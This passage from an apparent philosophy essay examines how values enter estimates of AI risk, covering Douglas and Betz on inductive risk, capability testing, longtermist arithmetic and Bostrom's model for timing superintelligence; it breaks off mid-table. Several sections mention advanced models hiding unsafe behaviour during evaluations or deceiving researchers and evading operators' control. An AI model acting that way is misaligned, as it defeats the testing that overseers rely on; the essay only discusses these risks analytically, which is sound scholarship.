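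Douglas's main example in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* is research on whether dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants, cause cancer. In 1978, toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study in which they had given female rats different doses of dioxin for two years and then examined slides of their livers for tumours. A pathologist re-examined the slides for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980, and a team of seven pathologists did so for the paper industry in 1990. The three evaluations produced different tumour counts from the same slides. The seven pathologists also disagreed among themselves and settled the classifications by majority vote.

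Douglas argues that when a slide doesn't settle whether a growth is cancerous, a pathologist studying dioxin should consider which mistake would be worse. Calling every borderline growth harmless will make dioxin look safer than it may be, and regulators may then protect the public too little. Calling every borderline growth cancerous will make dioxin look more dangerous, and industry may have to pay for needless regulation.

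She finds the same problem before and after this stage. Researchers have to pick a significance level before they compare the dosed rats with the others, and a stricter level produces fewer false alarms but more missed dangers. A larger experiment would reduce both kinds of error, but a two-year study of 200 rats already cost about $3 million.

Researchers also have to choose a model once they have the results. Some assume that dioxin is harmless below a certain dose, while others assume that the risk shrinks with the dose but never disappears. A study with 50 rats at each dose can't detect a 1 percent rise in cancer, so finding no extra tumours at the lowest dose doesn't show which model is right. Countries that assumed a harmless dose set limits about 100 times higher than countries that did not.

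Douglas distinguishes two roles for values in science. In a *direct* role, a value is itself the reason for a choice. This is proper when scientists decide which problem to study or refuse to experiment on people without their consent. In an *indirect* role, a value helps someone decide how much uncertainty to accept, given the consequences of a mistake. Douglas allows only the indirect role when scientists gather and interpret evidence. A pathologist may take special care not to miss a cancer because a missed cancer could lead to deaths, but a wish to see dioxin banned must not be her reason for recording one.

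Values also play a smaller indirect role as the evidence improves. When a slide leaves no real doubt, the consequences of a mistake give the pathologist no reason to classify it differently.

### Betz's defence of value-free estimates

*In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz 2013) accepts much of this reasoning but argues that scientists can avoid the conclusion. Betz says the argument works if scientists must give policymakers plain answers, such as "dioxins cause cancer" or "the safe dose is X", but they can hedge instead. They can count the tumours under several classifications, run the analysis with more than one model, and report the whole range of results. They can also make a conditional statement, such as "if you find these error rates acceptable, then the data support this limit", without endorsing the error rates themselves.

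Betz answers the worry about endless levels of uncertainty in the same way. If a scientist doubts her estimate, she can weaken it until it is as secure as the statement that plutonium is toxic or that coal burns. In the extreme case, she can say that nobody knows. Such statements could still be false, but Betz thinks that this possibility has no bearing on real decisions.

Betz's model is the guidance that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gives its authors. Scientists who understand a process well can state a full probability distribution. Those who know less might give a range, an order of magnitude or only the direction of a change, and those who understand very little should say so. He also defends this approach on democratic grounds. He thinks elected bodies should decide how much risk a society takes, and that scientists who quietly build their own caution into their findings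 take part of that decision away from them.

This seems right as far as it goes, and it suits the AI debate, where many people give a single figure that they could not defend against one twice as large. If an expert hedges by replacing "5 percent" with "between 2 and 8 percent", the two regulators can still use the formula to decide, because the whole range lies above one threshold and below the other. But if she can honestly say only "between half a percent and 30 percent", the formula no longer gives either regulator a decision.

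Betz could fairly reply that they are then in a hard position, and that a made-up figure would only hide it. But experts who hedge more also tell their audience less. "It is possible that AI will kill everyone" and "it is possible that a pause will lead to millions of deaths" are both unlikely to be wrong. An adviser who must say something useful has to choose how much precision to give up for a lower risk of error, and that choice again depends partly on how bad a mistake would be. Betz concedes that scientists may lack the time or means to identify and report every uncertainty, and he treats value-free advice as an ideal to approach.

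Other philosophers draw the line according to the scientist's audience. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, grants that critics were right about Rudner's original argument but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise governments. John, in *Inductive risk and the contexts of communication*, holds that the argument doesn't apply when scientists communicate with the public. Jeffrey's vaccine example suggests one reason the audience might matter. An adviser to one ministry can ask what the ministry would lose by a mistake, but a public report has readers like the doctor and the vet, who would lose different things by the same mistake.

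### Testing AI systems

AI developers run *capability tests* to find out whether a model can do something dangerous, such as guide a beginner through making a pathogen. They can't test for everything. A developer that spends most of its testing budget on biological weapons and little on manipulation has judged that biological weapons deserve more attention. Values play a direct and legitimate role in this choice, as they do in choosing which disease to study. This choice misleads people only if the developer then announces that it found "no dangerous capabilities" without saying which ones it tested for.

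The developer must also choose how to test. A written exam on virology is quick, but a model might pass it and still be useless to a beginner in a laboratory. A trial in which beginners attempt laboratory tasks would show more about the danger, but would take longer and cost more. A developer that settles for the exam accepts a greater chance of error, and the pass mark determines whether the errors are mostly false alarms or missed dangers.

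Researchers must next decide when a result rules out a danger. Navaie (2026) stresses in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that safety researchers have to show that something is absent, which is much harder than showing that a model can do a task. A small survey in the paper illustrates the difficulty. Navaie checked ten papers on AI alignment and found none whose central claims had been independently verified. With so few papers, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true share of verified papers runs from zero to 27.8 percent.

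The arithmetic is the same for a model that behaves well in ten tests out of ten. By the method Navaie uses, at 95 percent confidence, its true failure rate could be as high as 27.8 percent. The developer would need about 35 tests without a failure to bring that upper limit below 10 percent, and about 380 to bring it below 1 percent. The developer can calculate what each number of tests would show, but how low the limit must be, and whether to use 95 percent confidence rather than 90 or 99, depend on how bad a failure would be.

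The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. Navaie warns that an advanced model might hide unsafe behaviour during an evaluation. A model that did so could pass all 380 tests. Whether a particular model does this is a factual question, and caring more about the danger doesn't help answer it.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, find a related weakness in many *safety cases* for AI, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe to use in a given setting. They object that these arguments often treat a system as safe because its developer found nothing wrong with it before release. In aerospace, by contrast, the case for an engine's safety also rests on the decisions engineers made while designing it. This criticism concerns the quality of the evidence rather than how much risk is acceptable.

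When Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter safeguards as a precaution. The company's policy required these safeguards for any model that could substantially help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but it said it could no longer clearly rule out the possibility, as it had for earlier models.

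The threshold formula can explain this combination, though Anthropic did not present its reasoning that way. Adding unnecessary safeguards wastes some money and blocks some innocent requests, but withholding a harmless model is a much greater loss. *D* is therefore smaller for the decision to add safeguards than for the decision to withhold the model, and so the threshold is lower. The same probability of danger can be too high for release without safeguards but low enough for release with them, especially since safeguards reduce the danger. A critic who accepted every test result but thought the possible harm much worse could still argue that Anthropic should have withheld the model.

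Anthropic's rule also settled the burden of proof by requiring the safeguards unless the company could rule out that the model was dangerous. Other institutions differ in which errors they try hardest to avoid. Douglas observes that emergency rooms treat many people for heart attacks they are not having, to miss as few real ones as possible, while criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent.

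Navaie wants AI safety to be more like the emergency room. On this view, the evidence for a safety claim should be stronger the more severe and irreversible a failure would be, and researchers should examine every such claim as though it were false. This applies Rudner's fourth line to AI and is a reasonable response to a large *H*. But the threshold also depends on *D*, and Navaie's version of the principle omits the harm that excessive caution would do. Someone who considers only *H* will never find the evidence for release sufficient. Advocates of speed who consider only *D* make the opposite mistake.

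People can also disagree about the burden of proof while agreeing about how bad a mistake would be. The reviewer in Reason who demanded extraordinary evidence for the claim that AI will kill everyone may just think the claim is very improbable to begin with. Gary Marcus's view that people shouldn't ignore a possibility they can't rule out makes more sense as a view about the harm a mistake would do. Better evidence could satisfy the reviewer, but someone who shares Marcus's concern might still want precautions at a probability the reviewer considers negligible.

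### Caution, fear and hope

In the formula, values affect *D* and *H* but should not affect *p*. A regulator who puts the danger at 5 percent may lower her threshold from 10 percent to 1 percent because she has come to care more about future generations, but she should keep her estimate at 5 percent because she has learned nothing new about the system. Raising the estimate out of fear or lowering it out of hope would be the mistake of inferring a fact from a value. Douglas, who gives values a larger place in science than Jeffrey or Betz does, agrees that wanting something to be true is no reason to believe it.

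A simple way to check whether values have influenced an estimate of probability is to change the stakes and keep the evidence fixed. If a scientist learns that a vaccine is meant for monkeys rather than people, her estimate of the chance that it contains live virus shouldn't change. Similarly, an AI forecaster who has estimated the probability that a system will evade its operators' control can ask whether she would give the same estimate if the worst the system could then do was delete some files.

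Raising an estimate "to be on the safe side" can also count the same caution twice. Suppose an expert believes the danger is 5 percent but tells a minister it is 15. The minister would hold back a system only above 50 percent if she thought releasing a dangerous system and holding back a safe one were equally bad. She thinks releasing a dangerous one is worse, so she has already lowered her threshold to 10 percent. She therefore holds back a system that her own values would have led her to release if the expert had told her what he believed.

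Fear can also distort how people read tests. Navaie writes that an apparent pass may itself be evidence that a model is deceiving its testers. A pass does prove little if the model might be pretending, but someone who becomes more worried whatever the result is no longer learning from the test. A pass and a failure can't both make danger more likely, because the probability before the test is an average of the probabilities that would follow each result.

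Caution is harder to distinguish from distortion in borderline cases. Suppose that evaluators read 200 transcripts of a model's behaviour and find 6 that are clearly dangerous and 14 that are doubtful. A strict evaluator counts all 20 and reports a rate of 10 percent, while a lenient one counts only the 6 and reports 3 percent. Neither has invented any evidence, and Douglas would allow each to consider which mistake is worse. Yet their values have changed the estimate, and a reader who sees only one figure can't tell that they have. Betz's remedy is easy to apply here, since the evaluators can report both counts and explain how they differ.

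Forecasts of extinction can't be checked against records, and the effects of small choices in them multiply. Suppose a disaster requires five things to happen, and the evidence allows any probability between 50 and 70 percent for each, given that the earlier ones have happened. A forecaster who always picks the lowest figure gets a total of about 3 percent, and one who always picks the highest gets about 17 percent. Both stay within the evidence at every step, yet their totals fall on opposite sides of a 10 percent threshold. But choices of this size can't produce a figure like Yudkowsky's 99.5 percent, which would need a probability of about 99.9 percent at each of the five steps.

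## Present lives weighed against future generations

The threshold for treating an AI system as safe depended on *H*, the harm a dangerous system would do. If that harm is human extinction, two people can agree exactly about what would happen and still assign very different numbers to *H*. One may count only the eight billion people who would die, while the other also counts everyone who would have lived later, which could be so many people that the eight billion hardly affect the total.

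### Parfit's three outcomes

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) asks readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see the biggest difference between peace and the 99 percent war. With today's population, that war would kill about 7.9 billion people, and killing the survivors would add only 80 million deaths. Parfit believed the difference between the two wars was far greater.

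His reason is that the survivors could still have a very long history. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If that whole possible history lasted a day, civilisation so far would take up a fraction of a second. The comparison rests on the descriptive premise that the survivors would rebuild. If they were going to die out within a century anyway, the two wars would be much closer to equally bad.

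Parfit thought that two very different groups would agree that extinction is uniquely bad. Classical utilitarians, who judge outcomes by their total happiness, would regret all the happiness that extinction prevents. The other group cares little about that total and a great deal about science, art and progress towards a just world, and would expect the highest achievements to lie ahead. In *The Precipice*, Ord adds an appeal to the past, arguing that our generation would be the one to break a partnership that goes back about 10,000 generations. So a person can think extinction uniquely bad without believing that more happy people make the world better.

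### Bostrom's arithmetic

Parfit considered only the Earth. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, works out how many people could live around other stars. He takes the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, and supposes that it contains about 10¹³ stars (a 1 followed by 13 zeros). He then makes two estimates:

- *Biological people.* If each star could support 10¹⁰ people, the supercluster could hold 10²³. Every second of delay in settling it then costs more than 10¹³ potential lives, or over ten trillion.
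- *Simulated minds.* If computers around each star could perform 10⁴² operations a second, and a human brain performs about 10¹⁷, each star could run 10²⁵ minds and the supercluster 10³⁸. Bostrom gives the loss as 10³⁸ lives for every century of delay, or about 10²⁹ a second.

The second figure is a little high, since a century has about three billion seconds and dividing by that gives closer to 3 × 10²⁸. Bostrom says the exact numbers don't matter as long as they are huge.

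These figures look like an argument for speed, because settling the supercluster one second sooner would add more lives than any charity could save. Bostrom concludes that utilitarians should care about safety instead. Galaxies last for billions of years, while our actions could realistically bring settlement forward by years or decades, so whether it happens matters far more than when. He reckons that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. (One percent of a billion years is 10 million years.)

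In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom showed that the argument does not depend on space travel or simulated minds. If a billion people live on Earth at any one time for the next billion years, each for a century, then 10¹⁶ people will live. Lowering the chance of losing them by a millionth of a percentage point, or 1 in 100 million, saves an expected 100 million lives. Including simulated minds raises his figure for the total number of future lives to 10⁵².

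Numbers like these support *longtermism*, the view that we should give great weight to how our actions affect the far future. Tarsney and Thomas (2020) observe in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* that its recent defenders all appeal in some way to the "astronomical scale" of that future.

### The value premises

The argument has several premises that the population figures don't support:

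1. If humanity avoids extinction, an enormous number of people will probably live. (Descriptive premise.)
2. Their lives will be worth living. (Mixed.)
3. It is better for people with good lives to exist than not to exist, even though nobody is worse off for never existing. (Value premise.)
4. The value of these lives adds up, so twice as many equally good lives are twice as good. (Value premise.)
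5. A life counts equally whenever someone lives it. (Value premise.)
6. A chance of a gain is worth the gain multiplied by its probability, however small the probability. (Value premise, about choosing under uncertainty.)
7. Some action would make extinction less likely. (Descriptive premise.)
8. So that action is worth more than almost anything that helps only people now alive. (Conclusion.)

Bostrom calls line 2 a weak assumption. People commonly think that even present lives are worth living, and a civilisation that could settle galaxies could presumably make lives at least as good. Line 2 would be a much stronger assumption for someone who expects a permanent dictatorship or simulated minds that mostly suffer.

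Jan Narveson, another philosopher, rejects line 3. He holds that happiness is good because it is good for people, so we have reason to make people happy but no reason to create more happy people. On this person-affecting view, the harm of extinction includes only the harm to people who exist anyway. Bostrom applied the view to the population of 2003. Sudden extinction would take an average of 40 years of life from each of about six billion people, a loss he put in the same "big ballpark" as poverty, hunger and disease. Preventing it would be very important, but wouldn't automatically come before everything else.

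Bostrom also noticed that if people alive today might survive long enough to enjoy what advanced technology makes possible, they have a reason to want it soon. A person-affecting utilitarian must then weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe. Bostrom returned to this trade-off in a 2026 model.

Ordinary opinion about having children gives Narveson some support. Most people think it would be wrong to conceive a child who would suffer terribly and die young. Many of them also think that a couple has no moral reason to have a child just because the child would be happy. If they are right, it is hard to see why the happiness of 10¹⁶ possible people would give us a reason to create them.

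But the person-affecting view also has an unpleasant consequence, which Parfit called the *non-identity problem*. Suppose a country chooses a cheap energy policy that will kill many people in three centuries. The policy also changes who meets whom and when they have children, so the people it kills would never have existed under the safer policy. If their lives were worth living until the disaster, the policy was not worse for any of them, and on a narrow person-affecting view nothing is wrong with it. In a later talk, Parfit called such implications clearly false and held that these deaths would be just as bad as any others. This is a strong reply to the claim that a bad outcome must be bad for somebody. It doesn't establish line 3, though, because people live in the future under either policy, and someone can want future people to live well without caring whether there are any.

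Parfit himself had trouble with line 4. If value simply adds up, then a world of ten billion people with wonderful lives is worse than some much larger world in which everyone's life is barely worth living. Suppose a wonderful life is worth 100 units and a life barely worth living is worth 1. Ten billion wonderful lives total a trillion units, so slightly more than a trillion lives barely worth living would be better. Parfit named this the *Repugnant Conclusion*. He looked for a theory that avoided it and also solved the non-identity problem, but admitted he had not found one.

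Someone who rejects adding up value across lives might judge an outcome by how well people's lives go on average. Extinction is then a loss only if later lives would have raised the average. Bostrom replies that his conclusion needs only some significant part of value to add up. That seems right, so a critic must reject adding up entirely. It also means that the people Parfit describes, who value the future for its art and science, can't simply use Bostrom's figures, because ten thousand good years might be enough for the highest achievements.

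Discounting changes the result more than anything else. At 1 percent a year, a life 10,000 years from now counts for less than 1 part in 10⁴³ of a life today, so even 10³⁸ such lives together count for far less than one living person. US government agencies use rates between 2 and 7 percent. Bostrom says his conclusion could hold with some discounting, but the rate would have to be tiny or fall over time. Utilitarians usually object to discounting lives at all, because they think a person's date of birth is no better a reason to neglect her than her place of birth.

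Part of a discount rate can be purely factual, however. If humanity may go extinct next century, benefits planned for the century after may reach nobody, so it makes sense to count them for less. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) finds that extinction risk makes societies more impatient in this way, so their incentives to prevent extinction weaken as the danger grows.

### How long the future is likely to last

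The philosopher David Thorstad uses a similar idea against longtermists in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023). People who warn about extinction often think it is quite likely, but if it is likely in every century, the future is probably short.

Suppose that each century carries the same probability of extinction, *r*, and that each century humanity survives is worth *v*. The expected value of the future is then

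*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

If *r* is 10 percent, this comes to 9*v*. Removing all the danger from this century, while leaving later centuries as they are, would raise it to 10*v*. The gain is one century's worth of value, whether *r* is 1, 10 or 50 percent. Even if life kept improving, so that the second century was worth 2*v*, the third 3*v* and so on, the gain at 10 percent would be only 10*v*. Saving a century of human life would be a great achievement, but it would be worth less than saving 10¹⁶ lives.

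Longtermists can reply that the danger won't stay constant. Perhaps humanity is in an unusually dangerous period, and the risk will fall almost to zero once it has settled other planets or built a superintelligence that protects it. If humanity would then last a billion years, or ten million centuries, removing a 10 percent danger now would add a million centuries on average. Bostrom's figure of 10 million years of acceptable delay depends on a similar assumption.

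That reply may be correct, but it is a forecast about centuries that nobody can observe, and caring more about future people is not evidence for it. Someone who expects one danger to follow another could therefore accept all four value premises and still deny that preventing extinction is worth nearly as much as Bostrom says.

### Small chances of enormous gains

Jeffrey's skater multiplied the value of each outcome by its probability, and few people would object. Under the same rule, we should give up a billion certain lives for a 1 in 10⁴⁰ chance of securing 10⁵² lives. Philosophers call this *fanaticism*. In the Truthdig essay, Torres illustrates it with a mugger who threatens to torture trillions of people in a parallel universe unless his victim gives him five dollars. Because the victim can't be certain that he is lying, she multiplies the harm by its probability and hands over the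 money.

Some defenders of the rule accept these results. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) instead explores a weaker rule, which requires us to prefer any option that *stochastically dominates* another. One option dominates another if, for every level of value, it gives at least as good a chance of reaching that level, and for some levels a better chance. Because we are very uncertain how much value the universe contains regardless of our choices, the weaker rule often favours the same long shots as multiplying would. But a long shot cannot dominate a safe choice if its probability is below a certain threshold, which the paper puts at probably no more than about 1 in a billion. A prize of 10⁵² hardly changes that threshold.

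A government could reject fanaticism by ignoring changes in probability below some small threshold, and still take seriously a pause that cut the risk of extinction from 10 to 6 percent, because that change is far above the threshold. A single donor may change the probability by less than 1 in a billion, so the same rule wouldn't necessarily require her to give to preventing extinction rather than fighting malaria.

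### What the theory permits

The argument's hardest implication does not depend on tiny probabilities of success. Suppose a policy would certainly kill 99 percent of humanity, leave the survivors able to rebuild, and slightly lower the chance that everyone dies. With 10¹⁶ future lives at stake, the argument implies that the deaths of 7.9 billion people are worth accepting if the chance of extinction falls by more than about 1 in 1.3 million.

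A defender can answer that no real policy fits this description. A war on that scale would raise the chance of extinction, almost certainly by more than 1 in 1.3 million, so the theory would normally condemn it. That is a good practical answer, but the theory's objection to killing billions of people still depends on the survivors' chances of recovery, and most of us think the killing is wrong whether or not they recover.

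People who believe in rights deny that anyone may kill an innocent person whenever this brings about a better outcome. They think, for example, that a surgeon may not kill one patient to save five others with his organs. A longtermist can agree. Someone who thinks that foreigners matter as much as her neighbours needn't think that the government may take everything her neighbours own to help foreigners. Similarly, someone who thinks that future people matter as much as present people needn't think that present people may be killed for their benefit. But many believers in rights also think that a right can give way if enough lives depend on it, so they need to explain why it doesn't give way when 10¹⁶ lives are at stake.

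Longtermists generally recommend much less than the theory alone would allow. In his 2003 paper, Bostrom argues that "standard utilitarians" should, by their own principle, favor safer technological development. In *The Precipice*, Ord suggests spending at least 100 times as much on existential risks as the world does now, with perhaps 1 percent of gross world product as a later target. It would be unfair to report the theory's most extreme implication as a policy that longtermists support, though critics may think their moderation is inconsistent with the theory.

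A remark by Yudkowsky is harder to classify. In 2023, he proposed in Time that governments ban large AI training runs everywhere and be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war. Someone on Twitter then asked how many people were "allowed to die" to prevent artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. He answered, as quoted by Truthdig, that enough people should survive, close to one another and with a lasting source of food, for "a viable reproductive population, with room to spare", because then "there's still a chance of reaching the stars someday". He later deleted the post, worried that people would read it as support for a nuclear first strike, which he had not proposed.

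Torres reads the remark as an expression of longtermism, and its mention of the stars supports this reading. But Yudkowsky's forecast also explains much of it. If the chance that AI kills everyone is 99.5 percent, as he estimates, the expected number of survivors is 40 million out of eight billion. A nuclear war that three billion people survived would be terrible, but someone who cared only about the present generation would still prefer it to building the AI. Concern for future people changes the choice when the war would leave fewer than 40 million survivors, and a viable reproductive population could be far smaller than that.

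With a 10 percent chance of extinction, however, AI would kill an expected 800 million people, while the same war would kill five billion. Anyone who counted only present lives would reject the war as a way of preventing AI, but someone who also counted 10¹⁶ future lives might accept it if it removed most of the AI risk and added little risk of its own. Quoting the remark without the forecast therefore makes the value placed on future lives look more important to the remark than it was, and quoting only the forecast would hide that value.

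### The case from people now alive

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley sympathize with longtermism but think governments shouldn't rely on it. *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes* gives two reasons. The first is that many people reject the premise that it would be an overwhelming loss if future generations never existed. The second is that the argument "overshoots", because a government that accepted the premise would demand extreme sacrifices from its citizens for minuscule reductions in risk. Voters would soon reject a government that, for example, cut pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies whose residents could never leave.

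Their alternative is the kind of cost-benefit analysis that US agencies already use for road safety. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. Combining Ord's estimates for the next century (10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for nuclear war) gives a risk of about 17 percent, or 1.85 percent per decade. On these figures, an American has about a 1 percent chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

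Shulman and Thornley then consider a package of measures that includes better protective equipment, vaccine prototypes, monitoring of waste water for new pathogens, arms control and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The calculation goes as follows:

- With a world population below nine billion, a catastrophe would kill at least 5/9 of Americans, assuming that everyone faces the same risk. Lowering its probability by 0.1 points saves an expected 181,500 American lives.
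- At $7 million per life, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- Discounting at 7 percent a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion.
- About 80 percent of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans alive today.

So the package passes a cost-benefit test even if we ignore foreigners and future generations. With less cautious assumptions, including a fall in risk of 0.5 percentage points, Shulman and Thornley find benefits more than 20 times the cost. They also argue that a government that funded everything passing this test would reduce existential risk by almost as much as one that followed longtermism strictly.

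The weak point in the calculation is the estimate that the package would reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a vast number of worlds that fit our evidence, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This makes the estimate easier to picture but gives little reason to believe it. The package would break even at about 0.06 points, so someone who puts the chance of a global catastrophe this decade below that would reject the calculation however much she valued her own life. Her disagreement would be descriptive, and better evidence about the risks could change her mind.

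The calculation has its own value premises, such as the price of a life and the discount rate, but governments already apply these to roads and pollution. A reader can therefore worry about AI without caring about humanity's distant future. It is less clear how much sacrifice that worry justifies. Shulman and Thornley set aside at most $10 billion of the package for AI safety and governance, and research of that kind requires very little sacrifice from anyone. A long pause in AI development might deprive people now alive of medical treatments they need, and they would have to weigh those losses against their own chance of dying in an AI catastrophe.

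## Extinction risk weighed against benefits to people now alive

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) weighs the cures that superintelligence might bring against the danger of building it. Bostrom counts only people alive now, whereas his 2003 paper counted everyone who might ever live. He finds that people alive now would often gain by accepting a high risk that AI will kill them.

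The paper starts from the fact that about 170,000 people already die each day. Yudkowsky and Soares say that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence, and Bostrom answers that everyone also dies if nobody builds it, most of us within a few decades. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who may die in surgery but will soon die without it. He therefore rejects the popular comparison with Russian roulette.

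### Where the 97 percent comes from

Bostrom assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average. He also assumes that a superintelligence that didn't kill everyone would develop medicine that kept people as healthy as 20-year-olds. Healthy people of about that age in rich countries have roughly a 0.07 percent chance of dying in any year. Someone who always faced that chance could expect to live another 1/0.0007 years, or about 1,400.

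Suppose that launching a superintelligence today would kill everyone with probability *x*. People could then expect (1 − *x*) × 1,400 more years, which is better than 40 if

*x* < 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent.

If the new medicine added only 20 years, people would be comparing (1 − *x*) × 60 with 40, and the limit would fall to 33 percent.

The general version uses four symbols:

- *m*₀ is a person's yearly chance of dying without superintelligence (1/40, or 2.5 percent);
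- *m*₁ is the yearly chance of dying after a successful launch (1/1,400);
- *q*₀ is how good a year of life is without superintelligence;
- *q*₁ is how good a year of life is after a successful launch.

Someone whose yearly chance of dying stays at *m* can expect 1/*m* more years. Life without superintelligence is therefore worth *q*₀/*m*₀, and an immediate launch is worth (1 − *x*) × *q*₁/*m*₁. Launching now is better than never launching if

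*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁)/(*q*₁ × *m*₀).

If a year of life after the launch is twice as good as a year now, the limit rises from 97.1 to 98.6 percent with the 1,400-year lifespan, and from 33 to 67 percent with the 60-year one.

Some readers took 97 percent to be the risk Bostrom considers acceptable. He replied that the model shows only that, if its assumptions hold, launching would raise life expectancy at any risk below that level. He had built more complicated models because this one leaves out so much. His reply is fair, because "launching would raise average life expectancy" is a descriptive claim. It supports a launch only if we add the value premise that people should take whatever gamble gives them the most expected years.

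### Waiting for a safer launch

Developers could also launch later, after more safety research. In Bostrom's second model, the risk falls by a fixed percentage each year while people go on dying at the usual rate. If *r* is the rate at which the risk falls (about 0.105 for a fall of 10 percent a year), waiting stops being worthwhile when the risk has come down to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*).

After that, the chance of dying during another year's wait outweighs the gain in safety.

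If the risk falls by 10 percent a year, this point comes when the risk is about 19 percent. People should then wait 9.4 years if the risk starts at 50 percent, eight months if it starts at 20 percent, and not at all if it starts at 5 percent. Slow progress on safety can be a reason to launch sooner. If the risk falls by only 1 percent a year, they should launch as soon as it is below 69 percent, because further waiting would make them only slightly safer and many of them would die in the meantime.

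A later version of the model lets the speed of safety research vary. Bostrom expects a burst of progress once AGI exists, because researchers will be able to study the real system and use it to help them. In one scenario, AGI is five years away, and the risk falls by 5 percent a year until it arrives. The risk then falls at 70 percent a year for about four months, at 25 percent for the next year, and more slowly after that. If launching today would carry a 20 percent risk, the best pause after AGI arrives is about nine months. If developers could also speed up the work before AGI, the best plan in the model would be to skip the five years and then pause for 1.3 years.

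Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The advice to hurry depends heavily on the burst of progress, whose speed he chose for illustration. Someone who expects an advanced system to deceive the people studying it could reject that advice without disagreeing with him about values.

### How the values move the launch date

Most of the inputs so far are descriptive: how often people die, how dangerous a launch would be today, how fast research reduces the danger, and what medicine could achieve. There is little evidence yet about any of them except the death rate. The model's value inputs are:

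- a discount rate, which covers only impatience, since the model already includes the chance of dying before a benefit arrives;
- the quality weights *q*₀ and *q*₁;
- a measure of how much people dislike gambling with their lives;
- any extra priority given to people who are worse off.

Some of these also have a factual side. How rich and healthy people would be after a launch is a forecast, but how many ordinary years one of those years is worth is a value judgment. Surveys can measure how people feel about gambles with their own lifespans, and Bostrom takes his figure from health economics, but the average survey answer can't show that anyone may gamble with everybody's life.

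The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* give the best delay under different values. Each row below adds an assumption to the row above it.

| Values | 20% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 50% a year | 50% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only length of life counts | 8 months | 3.9 years | 9.4 years | Launch now |
| 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
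| Life is twice as good after launch | Launch now | 3.2 years | 6.7 years | Launch now |
| People dislike gambling with their lives | 1.1 years | 3.6 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

When research halves the risk every year, the choice of values hardly matters, and the recommended wait before launch is three or four years in all four rows. When the risk falls by only 1 percent a year, a modest discount rate changes the recommendation from an immediate launch to a wait of 29 years. So how much people's values matter depends partly on a fact, the speed of safety research.

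Launching at the best time in the model can still be very dangerous. With all the assumptions in the last row, a risk of killing everyone that starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year is still 21 percent at launch. If it falls by 1 percent a year, it is 48 percent at launch.

A better life after launch makes the optimal launch date earlier, but only up to a point, because people also have more reason to make sure they survive to enjoy it. With a 3 percent discount rate and a risk that falls by 10 percent a year, launching immediately is never optimal under the formula if the risk is above about 34 percent, even if life afterwards would be a million times better.

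Risk aversion generally pushes the date back. Bostrom observes that few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining years and dying on the spot. In his utility function, twice as many years (adjusted for quality and discounted) are about 1.67 times as good, so someone with these preferences would refuse the coin toss but accept a gamble with a 60 percent chance of doubling those years and a 40 percent chance of immediate death. Many people who refused the coin toss would surely refuse this gamble too, and for them the delays in the last row are too short.

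### Why discounting can work in either direction

Discounting reduces the value of the extra centuries that a successful launch would bring, but hardly reduces the value of the next few decades. An impatient person therefore has less reason to risk those decades and should launch later. But if life after a launch would also be much better, her impatience makes her want that improvement soon.

Bostrom's tables show both effects for a risk that starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year. If life after launch is longer but no better, raising the discount rate from 1.5 to 3 to 5 percent lengthens the best delay from 10.4 to 11.3 to 12.5 years. If life is also twice as good, the same change shortens it from 7.7 to 6.7 to 5.7 years.

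The formula also shows where the direction changes. A higher discount rate hastens the launch only if

*q*₁/*q*₀ > 1 + (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/*r*.

Life after launch has to be at least 1.23 times as good as life now if the risk falls by 10 percent a year, and at least 3.4 times as good if it falls by 1 percent a year. So two equally impatient people who agree about how good life after launch would be can still draw opposite conclusions from their impatience if they disagree about how fast safety research will reduce the risk.

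*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models AI as bringing faster growth and a risk of extinction. Here too, a higher discount rate reduces the weight of both possible later extinctions and later growth.

### When the benefit is wealth

The economist Charles Jones asked a related question in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In his simplest model, AI makes people richer without making them live longer, and society chooses when to stop using it. Consumption grows by 10 percent in each year of use, but each of those years also carries a 1 percent chance that the AI kills everyone.

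Another year of AI is worth the danger as long as people value a year of life at less than ten times what they consume in a year. In Jones's example they start at six times. As they grow richer, more consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose by dying, so eventually they reach ten and stop. How soon this happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value:

| Value of each doubling of consumption | Years of AI use | Final consumption | Total risk of extinction |
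|---|---|---|---|
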